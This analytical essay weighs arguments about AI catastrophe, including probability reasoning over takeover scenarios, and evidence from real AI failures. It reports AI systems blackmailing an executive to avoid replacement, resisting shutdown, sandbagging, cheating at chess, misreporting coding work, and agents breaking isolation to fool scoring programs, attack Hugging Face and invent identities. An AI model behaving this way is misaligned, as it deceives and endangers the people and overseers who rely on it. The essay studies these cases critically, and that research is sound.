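The proxy theorem covers the dopamine drip fairly well. People value pleasure, but a goal of maximising it leaves out other things they value, such as freedom, friendship and achievement. These take resources that could produce more pleasure, so an AI that maximises the proxy as far as possible lets them fall to their minimum. This holds however intelligent the AI is. The theorem doesn't cover an AI that stops early, protects what its goal leaves out or lets people revise the goal.

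The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell doesn't cover the smiley faces, because its proxy is made of things that people value, and nobody values a galaxy full of microscopic smiley faces. The AI in that scenario fails because its classifier goes wrong on pictures that weren't in its training data. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies here, as it does to almost any two rewards that differ, but it shows only that some increase in the proxy reward would make things worse. Whether a classifier would make this mistake depends on how networks generalise. Yudkowsky's later version, in which the AI wires real people's faces into permanent smiles, is closer to the drip, because people do value smiles and the AI ignores everything else about them.

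In both stories the AI also has to escape human control. The power-seeking theorems show that an AI has a reason to avoid shutdown if it optimises well and has a typical goal, but they don't show that it would take over the world.

The theorems apply even less directly to trained systems. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that these systems will tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". This condition is demanding, because a trained network may not pursue any goal very consistently. It may also have learned a different goal, which is the failure that MIRI now worries about most. The proxy theorems instead describe an AI that faithfully pursues a goal its designers chose badly. They can also apply to a goal the AI learned by accident, but only if it pursues that goal hard enough.

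Developers can also limit how hard a system optimises. For example, they often penalise a language model for moving too far from the model they started with. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that treat such limits as a way to reduce the harm from a bad objective. In the example with two goods, an AI that stops at *a* = 7 leaves its user with 3.04, while one that continues to 9.999 leaves them with −4.61, though both have the same faulty goal. Someone has to test a trained system to find out which of the two it resembles.

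## How far a scenario or its rebuttal should move a probability

The theorems show that some designs can go wrong, but none of them gives the probability of a disaster. People usually estimate that probability from scenarios, and how much a rebuttal should change their estimate depends on how the scenarios are related.

Suppose there are ten independent disaster scenarios, each with a 5 percent chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95^10, or 59.9 percent, so the chance of disaster is 40.1 percent. If a critic proves that one of the scenarios is impossible, our estimate should fall by about three points, to 37.0 percent.

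Suppose all ten routes depend on the same assumption, as Loosemore thought the scenarios he attacked did. If the assumption has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each route would then have an independent 5 percent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 20.1 percent. Closing one route still makes little difference, but refuting the assumption reduces the total to zero.

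A single long story is more fragile, because a critic can refute it by refuting any one step. If it has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has a 34.9 percent chance.

Real routes to disaster are rarely independent. An AI that can design a virus can probably also break into computers, and a government that supervises one laboratory well will probably supervise the others well. Ten routes at 5 percent each give a total of 50 percent if no two of them can happen together, but only 5 percent if either all of them happen or none does. Shared causes therefore usually bring the total below 40.1 percent, the figure for independent routes. For a chain of steps, shared causes usually raise the probability. If each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance on its own, and the same facts make all of them likely, the probability of the whole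 chain could be as high as 90 percent.

Closing one route may also make the others more likely, because an AI that finds it closed can try another. The total probability may therefore fall by less than three points.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a risk conjunctive if several conditions must all hold and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. It notes that real disasters can mix the two, for instance by requiring either C1 and C2 together or C3 alone. If C1, C2 and C3 are independent and have chances of 60, 50 and 10 percent, the chance of disaster is 37 percent. Ruling out C3 lowers it to 30 percent, while ruling out C1 lowers it to 10 percent. So it helps to know which condition a rebuttal removes before asking whether the rebuttal succeeds.

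### Vivid stories and incomplete lists

Psychologists have found that people reason badly about both stories and lists. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. A suspension for any reason must be at least as likely as a suspension together with an invasion, yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for a suspension and 0.47 percent for both events.

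They found the same pattern when they asked 245 students about floods. The students put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people anywhere in North America at 2.2 percent, but they put the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 percent. The earthquake makes the flood easier to imagine because it supplies a cause, but it also rules out every flood with a different cause.

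The wording of the question affects how often people make this kind of mistake. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about heart attacks, about two thirds of people made it when asked for percentages, but only about a quarter did when asked how many people out of 100. Someone judging a disaster scenario might do better to imagine 100 possible futures and count how many contain every step.

*Fault Trees* (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, tested whether people notice what is missing from a list of possible failures. The list was a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, and it showed reasons why a car might not start. It had branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and so on, and a last branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full tree put 7.8 percent of failures in that last branch. Other people saw a tree without three of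 the main branches. To account for what was missing, they should have put about 46.8 percent under "all other problems", but they put only 14.0 percent there. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow enough for the missing branches.

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is, as the experiments with forecasts show, so someone who reads the Sable story may become too sure that events will follow a similar course. A list of scenarios can also look complete when it isn't, as with the fault trees. Someone who has seen critics answer every scenario on a list may therefore be too sure that nothing else can go wrong.

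A better method is to assign a separate probability to routes to disaster that nobody has named. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI disaster at 20 percent, with 12 percentage points for named routes and 8 for unnamed ones. If they hear a new scenario and give it 2 points, those points should usually come out of the 8, leaving the total at 20 percent. The total should rise only if the scenario shows they had underestimated what AIs could do. If a critic then refutes the scenario, they should remove its 2 points but keep most of the 6 left for unnamed routes, unless the critic's reason also applies to those routes.

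The size of the unnamed entry in this method is a guess. Mechanics know from experience how often cars fail for each reason, but nobody has comparable figures for superintelligence. People can overlook ways of surviving as well as ways of failing. The fault-tree experiments justify leaving room for both, but we can't work out from them how much.

Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the diagram split it into two branches. A writer who divides "the AI escapes" into six kinds of escape may therefore make escape seem more likely without adding evidence.

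### Many routes with some of the same steps

Kaj Sotala's book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, is the most systematic case that AI could go wrong in many ways, any of which could lead to disaster. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) agreed with critics that the usual story has too many "burdensome details". In that story, researchers build an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes, and takes over the world.

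Sotala offers alternatives for each step. An AI that isn't superintelligent might still be dangerous if it is good enough at one crucial thing, such as biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. It might not have to escape, because its owners could release it for profit, out of ideology or trust, or because they were dying and had nothing to lose. It could also stay officially confined while its company followed all its advice, because the advice had always been right and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

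An AI might act before it is sure of winning. If several AIs are preparing to take over, each has a reason to act before the others do, even if its own chances are poor. One of Sotala's example scenarios, "The wars of the desperate AIs", describes many weak AIs attacking for this reason and doing catastrophic damage before people contain them. In another, companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to AIs because the results are good and profitable.

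Because of these alternatives, the general danger is harder to refute than the original story. A critic who shows how to contain an AI perfectly has not ruled out that its owner will release it. But the number of scenarios someone can construct from these alternatives is a poor guide to their combined probability.

Suppose a disaster has three steps: an AI gains a dangerous ability, gains freedom to act, and turns against people. Suppose each step can happen in three independent ways, each with a 40 percent chance. Choosing one way for each step makes 27 different stories, each with a 6.4 percent chance. Each step has a 78.4 percent chance of happening in at least one way, so the chance of all three is 48.2 percent, far higher than the chance of any one story. Treating the 27 stories as independent would put the chance that at least one happens at about 83 percent, which is far too high because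 the stories reuse the same nine parts.

Sotala (2016) had already noted in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI's routes to power could overlap. An AI that had gradually gained a lot of power might then find a way to become much more powerful all at once.

A critic can also look for the step with the fewest alternatives. In the LessWrong post *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner asked readers for better arguments, and several answered with ways an AI could kill people. One commenter replied to them that there were plenty of means and that "the weak spot is motivation". If every route needs an AI that wants to do something terrible, a good reason to think AIs won't want to do so would count against all of them. Another commenter replied with disasters that don't require such an AI. A person could use a narrow AI to design a virus, an AI running much of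 the world could make a catastrophic mistake, or an arms race over AI could lead to war. A rebuttal about motives doesn't affect these scenarios, but they also don't support the claim that AIs will have bad motives.

Zoellner treats arguments much as Sotala's critics might treat routes. He ignores long lists of claims, because anyone can collect a hundred points on either side. He thinks most of the short arguments amount to the same claim, that a powerful system might do something unpredictable and terrible, so he counts them together as one bit of evidence. One bit doubles the odds. Starting from a 13 percent chance of doom, that gives about 23 percent, although Zoellner writes 30. Ten independent arguments worth one bit each would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise 13 percent to more than 99 percent, so the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the arguments are independent.

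Zoellner goes too far in preferring arguments of one or two sentences. As a commenter pointed out, a long explanation may only make clear which claim the speaker has in mind, and that doesn't make the claim less likely. Leaving out a necessary premise doesn't make a claim more likely either. Another commenter said the arguments for survival were as incomplete as those for doom, in which case Zoellner's answer comes mostly from the 13 percent he started with.

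### Many steps to one disaster

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the danger into six claims about the world by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AIs that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how power would help them (65 percent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build such AIs (80 percent).
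3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the AIs people use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true. The first three multiply to 20.8 percent. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5 percent, so he gave the last three together roughly a one-in-four chance. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

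As with Grace's three claims, refuting any one of these claims would weaken many scenarios at once. Carlsmith wrote that he would be far less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one of them was false.

He also listed reasons to distrust his number, including the multiple-stage fallacy, which Harms later found in the Bulldog's estimate. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds once the early steps had happened. The disaster could also happen without all six claims being true, for instance if someone built a dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, so his number is a lower bound on the probability of disaster. But he noted that using very few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

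In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares thought Carlsmith had not done enough to avoid the fallacy. He pointed out that multiplying six steps at about 50 percent each gives about 1.6 percent, while three such steps give 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method of multiplying steps.

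Soares's standard example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver divided the path to the nomination into six stages and put the overall chance at about 2 percent, roughly the result of multiplying six 50 percent chances.

One miss doesn't prove that a 2 percent forecast was bad, but a small model shows how such a forecast can go wrong. Suppose a candidate must survive six stages. There is a 20 percent chance that he is an excellent campaigner, who survives each stage 90 percent of the time, and an 80 percent chance that he is a weak one, who survives each stage 40 percent of the time. His chance of surviving the first stage is 50 percent. If he survives the first two, he is probably an excellent campaigner, and his chance of surviving the third is 68 percent. His chance of surviving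 all six is about 11 percent, compared with 1.6 percent if we keep the chance at 50 percent for every stage.

Carlsmith agreed that people should look for hidden causes like this and make each one a premise of its own. He suggested a rapid rise in AI capability and a generally incompetent civilisation as possible causes. But he thought some of the uncertainties were largely separate. For instance, the difficulty of giving an AI safe goals seems to have little to do with when people will be able to build one. He also insisted that some claims really do have many parts, whose probabilities should be multiplied. An example is the prediction that next New Year's Day lightning will hit you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery.

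Soares assigned 85, 95 and 95 percent to the steps in a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument, for a total of about 77 percent. When he estimated all six steps, he got about 69 percent. Splitting the argument lowered his estimate by about 8 points, but he and Carlsmith were more than 70 points apart, so most of their disagreement was about AI and how people would respond to it. Splitting would have a larger effect for someone less confident about each step.

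Soares also wrote a three-step argument for survival. Humanity would need to have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem would have to be fairly easy, and the research culture would have to take it seriously. If the probabilities of these steps are 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent. Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if not all three conditions were met, since researchers who weren't especially competent might still solve an easy problem. Carlsmith is right, and Soares had made the same objection to the argument for disaster.

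### When a failed attempt changes the next one

Some sceptics accept that AIs could try many routes to power but think nearly all the attempts would fail. They argue that a successful AI would have to be among the best in the world at persuasion, hacking, biology and managing large organisations. Some parts of its plan would need slow experiments that people might notice. Competition from rival AIs might also lead it to attack too early and alert everyone.

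On this view, the attempts aren't independent, because each failure makes the next attempt harder. If 1,000 AIs each have an independent 0.1 percent chance of taking over, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. If people instead respond to each failure by improving their defences enough to halve the next AI's chance, the total stays below 0.2 percent however many AIs try.

Defenders reply that an AI's abilities tend to improve together. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, so a future AI that is excellent at biology may well be excellent at hacking too. Sceptics answer that such an AI would still have to beat specialised AIs working for people. Defenders also point out that a failed attempt by one AI won't stop companies from building a more capable one.

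The outcome then depends on whether people learn from failures faster than AIs improve. Soares expected people to waste any warning. He noted that even after the coronavirus pandemic, governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although such research had few defenders and doubtful benefits. Carlsmith thought people would react strongly if an AI tried to kill everyone with a biological weapon and killed 50 million. Soares conceded that this might be enough, but he doubted that an AI able to kill that many people would be unable to kill everyone.

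The argument also depends on which disaster we want to prevent. Sotala counts an event as catastrophic if it kills ten million people or more. By that standard, the 50 million deaths would be a catastrophe even if they led to reforms that prevented extinction. The same argument may therefore be a reason to lower the probability of extinction and raise the probability of smaller disasters.

### Listing the ways to survive

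Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive. They think it is too easy to dismiss any story of destruction as speculation, and that people who expect to survive should have to tell a story too. They give four:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and AIs never become extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make them so powerful.
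- Alignment: extremely powerful AIs exist, but destroying humanity would not serve their goals.
- Oversight: some AIs do have such goals, but people can reliably detect them and turn them off.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so Herman Cappelen and his co-authors estimate how likely each is to succeed if the ones before it have failed. They then multiply the chances of failure. Some of the imaginary people they use to show the results are in this table:

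| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, though their estimates for each survival story differ by a factor of only nine. Cappelen and colleagues regard the strong optimist as unreasonable because each survival story faces serious problems. For instance, a ban would need the whole world to agree even though each country would gain by cheating, and oversight would have to keep working for thousands of years.

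They conclude that the chance of destruction is at least 5 percent. Even if there is an 80 percent chance that one of the plateaus saves us, the chance of destruction is below 5 percent only if alignment or oversight has more than a 75 percent chance of working when the plateaus fail.

This method has the problem that Soares found in Carlsmith's. The moderate optimist's 6.25 percent is four 50 percent chances multiplied together. Adding a fifth survival story, also at 50 percent, would cut the result to about 3.1 percent. Listing ways to survive therefore tends to push the estimate towards survival, even when the list's makers want to show that survival is hard.

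The defences can also fail from a shared cause. If both plateaus fail because companies and countries are racing one another, the same race will leave less time for work on alignment and oversight. Conditional probabilities can account for this in principle, but people must imagine living in a world where the earlier defences have failed, which Carlsmith warned is hard.

The result can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's either, because his estimate covers the years to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. Over that much time, even a risk of 0.01 percent a year adds up, reaching 39 percent after 5,000 years if each year's risk is independent of the others. But the risks might not be independent, since people who had learned to control AIs after a century might keep that knowledge.

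Rory Svarc's reply concentrates on alignment. Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to build AIs that serve some people at the expense of others, and so come into conflict with humans. Svarc points out that countries do this too, and that this isn't enough reason to think a powerful country would destroy humanity. To support that prediction, we would want a concrete mechanism, such as the country's nuclear weapons and the character of the people in charge of them. But Cappelen and colleagues deliberately avoid saying how AIs would destroy humanity.

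The critic, Svarc, is right to ask for a scenario at this point, because the step from conflict to destruction needs some support, and a plausible mechanism would provide it. The mechanism has to be realistic enough to show that conflict between people and powerful AIs could end in destruction and not merely in rivalry, but it doesn't have to be the one that eventually happens.

Svarc also examines the evidence that today's training methods are inadequate. One of the papers that Cappelen and colleagues cite describes a language model that learned to ask at least one question before solving a sum, even when it already had all the numbers. The model did learn the wrong goal, but that goal is very different from destroying humanity. The researchers who collected such cases said they had deliberately designed many of them, so the cases are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. Svarc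 adds that if market pressure shapes the goals of AIs, companies have a particularly strong reason to avoid AIs with the goal of destroying their customers.

If these points persuaded the alignment fan to raise the probability of alignment from 50 to 80 percent, the chance of destruction would fall from 21.6 to 8.6 percent. A reply to one survival story can have such a large effect because every route to destruction on the list requires alignment to fail. Svarc suggests inverting the four stories into a list of "doom stories". That would show more clearly how each defence might fail, but it wouldn't change the probabilities.

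### AI 2027 and its dates

Most scenarios have no dates, so nobody can check them until it is too late. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025, is an exception. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. In 2025 its AI agents are useful but unreliable. By March 2027 they are better than the best human programmers, and they then speed up AI research until superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. The story splits into two endings in the autumn of 2027. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against China and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, it slows down and people survive.

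In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, published grades for its 2025 predictions. Progress on quantitative measures had been very roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted, and most of the qualitative predictions were on track. One miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix faults in real software. The scenario expected 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best models that summer scored about 75.

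The forecasters graded their own work, which is a reason for some caution, although anyone can check the benchmark scores. If progress stayed at 65 percent of the predicted pace, superhuman programmers would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in early 2028.

*AI 2027* has already failed as a single story with all its details, as nearly every detailed forecast does. We learn little from that, because its authors never expected every date to be right. The grades on its predictions are more useful as evidence about how fast AI is improving. Suppose someone thought fast and slow progress were equally likely, then saw events in 2025 that were three times as probable if progress is fast. They should now give fast progress a 75 percent chance. If they think disaster has a 30 percent chance with fast progress and 5 percent with slow progress, their overall estimate of disaster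 rises from 17.5 to about 24 percent.

The figures of 30 and 5 percent stay the same throughout, because the 2025 results don't bear on them. Both endings of *AI 2027* follow from the same events in 2025 and 2026, so even if every prediction for those years came true, we could not tell from that whether the AI kills everyone. An optimist who expected rapid progress and obedient AIs would have predicted those years about as accurately.

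A missed date should count against the forecast of speed, and against the rest of the story only if the rest depends on speed. Here it partly does, because slower progress gives people more time to notice and fix problems. The authors and such an optimist would make different predictions about a later part of the story, set in the autumn of 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their most advanced AI has been deceiving them.

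## What failures of real AI systems show about the general claim

Nobody can dismiss a real failure as incoherent. Loosemore could argue that no superintelligent machine would put people in jars to make them happy. But when an AI system has broken a rule, the argument is about why it did so and how often that will happen.

A study of real failures can provide three kinds of evidence:

- An existence proof is a single real case showing that something can happen.
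- A rate is the share of cases in which it happens under stated conditions.
- Support for a mechanism is evidence about the cause. Researchers who have found the right cause should be able to predict failures that nobody has seen yet.

Supporting the general claim requires evidence of how often AI systems fail or why, and much of the early evidence showed only that they can fail. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of cases of specification gaming, in which a system meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the purpose. By 2020 the list had about 60 entries. In one of them, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Such cases show that designers don't always get the behavior they meant to reward.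 But nobody counted the systems that behaved as intended, so we can't use the list to estimate how often designers fail.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, which tested sixteen models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, an AI handles email for a fictional company and learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace it that afternoon. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which Anthropic wrote that models from every major developer it tested were willing to do some harm of this sort. Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no such case in real use.

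The 96 percent blackmail rate comes from one story, which Anthropic wrote to leave the AI almost no way to avoid replacement except blackmail. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the AI's goal and the company's, blackmail almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the threat and the conflict caused the blackmail, but it doesn't show how often an AI in a real office will face either one while also knowing a secret it could exploit.

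The models may also have been playing a role in what they took to be fiction. Anthropic tested this by having Claude Opus 4 first consider whether the situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. If what it wrote reflects what drove its choice, this is evidence against the idea that it misbehaved only because it recognised that the scenario was fictional.

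### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues doubted that experiments like this one could support the conclusions people drew from them. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. They examined research on "scheming", which they defined as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, a broader definition than Carlsmith's. The research reminded them of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

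Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe, who learned to use 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Researchers were delighted, but they recorded the most impressive moments and had no estimate of how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, then documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange, with no grammar. Terrace had hoped to prove that apes could use language, but his results ended most of the funding for the field.

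Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the research on scheming.

The first objection to evidence from real AI failures is that it relies on anecdotes. In a famous story from 2023, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and told the worker that it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

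Many studies also lack a proper control condition. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. When the models did so, the researchers warned of "sandbagging", in which an AI hides its abilities, but the models may simply have been following instructions. In another study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its chess games against Stockfish, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as real cheating. But the study could also count an unexpected move as a hack, even though the model might just have played badly.

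The third criticism is that the theory is weak. Researchers may tell a model to finish a set of sums no matter what and also to let itself be shut down. If it sometimes carries on, they report that it resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a model that is told to recommend dessert A but also that dessert B is better. That model might waver in the same way, and nobody would see that as a threat to humanity. They are right that the two cases could have the same cause, but the consequences differ, because an AI that ignores a shutdown command keeps running even if it was only confused.

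Finally, they object to language that attributes thoughts and wishes to models without enough evidence. They compare a model to an actor, because a prompt can give it almost any role. An actor can play a gangster convincingly, even while improvising, without revealing anything about what the actor would do at home.

Summerfield and colleagues don't think future scheming is unlikely. They say it could happen because specification gaming is well documented, the training data are full of human schemes, and agents already set their own intermediate goals. But they reject the argument that high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence. They also insist on testing capability and propensity separately, because a model that can deceive when told to is less worrying than one that deceives without being told to.

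Defenders of the experiments accept much of this, but reply that the need for controls depends on what a test is for. Researchers who want to find out how likely a model is to misbehave need good controls, because they can make a model do almost anything by asking. But if they want to find out whether a company's training has produced a model that always keeps to its rules, one clear violation shows that it has not, however contrived the situation. The defenders also think the comparison with actors supports their choice of words. Users nearly always deal with the same character, the helpful assistant, so it makes sense to ask what that character will do.

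Both replies seem sound, but they justify a narrower conclusion than many readers drew from the evidence. A contrived test can refute the claim that a model never blackmails anyone, but it can't support a forecast that AIs will commonly do so.

Researchers have begun to build the kind of measurement Summerfield and colleagues wanted. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides rubrics and test sets for 28 behavioural tendencies, and each set is meant to measure only one. The battery will be useful if people run it on many models and check the results against behaviour outside the tests.

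### How bad code changed other answers

Summerfield and colleagues praise *Emergent Misalignment* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) for testing carefully when a harmful behaviour spreads to new situations. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming answers that contained security holes and did not warn the user about them. On a small set of chosen questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

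Betley and colleagues also trained one copy on secure code, and another on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Neither became broadly misaligned, so insecure code alone doesn't produce the effect. It seems to matter that the answers are what a malicious or careless assistant would give to someone who trusted it.

If that explanation is right, other bad answers should have a similar effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that later researchers produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, and sometimes required only a very small addition to the network. The altered models may still refuse a direct request for help with something harmful, so the training does something other than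 switch off their refusals.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is also uneven, with some questions drawing far more misaligned answers than others. They could partly predict which questions would do this from the network's activity before the harmful training. They also varied the training schedule to look for a run that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Other researchers have tried adding a penalty during training to discourage the broad effect.

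This work gives MIRI some support, because training on one behaviour changed many others that nobody chose to train. It doesn't show that ordinary training does the same, since the researchers deliberately used bad examples. The same tendency to generalise could help developers if training on good conduct in a few areas improves conduct in others.

### Complaints from people at work

Experiments with planted temptations can't show how often AIs go against their users in ordinary work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied records of 20,574 sessions in which programmers used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. They found 16,118 places where a programmer pushed back because an agent had gone against the programmer's instructions or intentions.

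In 38 percent of these episodes the agent broke an explicit constraint. In 27 percent it misread what the programmer wanted, in 23 percent it misreported its own work, and in 10 percent it did more than the task called for. An episode can belong to more than one group. In about 90 percent, the only harm was that the programmer wasted effort and lost trust in the agent. A few were more serious, including unauthorised changes to cloud systems that put users' data at risk.

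Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to find and label the episodes. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93 percent of them genuine, but the severity labels matched the experts' in only 64 percent of cases. The records come from programmers who shared their sessions, and they omit every occasion when someone fixed the agent's work without saying so. The study also doesn't establish whether a model ignored a rule on purpose or lost track of it.

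A test with fixed tasks can catch some of the behaviour that users miss. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) checks whether coding agents stay within set boundaries. In the worst results, agents made unintended changes to the codebase in 59 percent of cases and wasted computing resources in 35 percent, often while appearing to complete the task. The rates depended on the design of the agent and its tools as well as on the model. A high rate may therefore be specific to one product, and a company might lower it without changing the model.

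Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for more serious behaviour outside laboratories. They accepted several criticisms of scheming research, including that experiments don't establish how common scheming is in the real world. They identified 698 incidents in 183,420 transcripts posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Some involved lying to users or getting around safeguards, but none was catastrophic. Their definition of an incident is wider than scheming, since it includes misaligned behaviour that nobody tried to hide.

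Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4 percent, but this doesn't measure how often AIs misbehave, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues found the posts with search terms related to scheming, and people rarely post screenshots of an AI that followed instructions. The trend may be more informative. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so greater public interest doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. More people using agents for longer tasks might explain much of the rest.

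### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and reported these counts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

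The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. METR used AI agents to analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most had several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
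| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR found that most of the agents were trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. About 60 percent were mainly interested in the scoring program, and about 30 percent in solutions or records. An early account in The Decoder, a news site, had said that the agents broke in to steal solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the findings, adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

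METR did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and it warns that the AI agents it used for the analysis were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. The 700 agents were copies of a few similar models, they read one another's messages, and some gave others orders, so they are not 700 independent cases and may be closer to one large failure.

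AISI had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

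AISI had given the agents access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so its figures don't apply to the models the public uses. The 10 runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. Most of the activity came from one long effort by one agent, which invented identities to win a software maintainer's approval for malicious code. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

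According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete the exercise, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. As at OpenAI, errors in the set-up had led some agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. But some misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to complete the task properly. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agents believed the people they dealt with were real.

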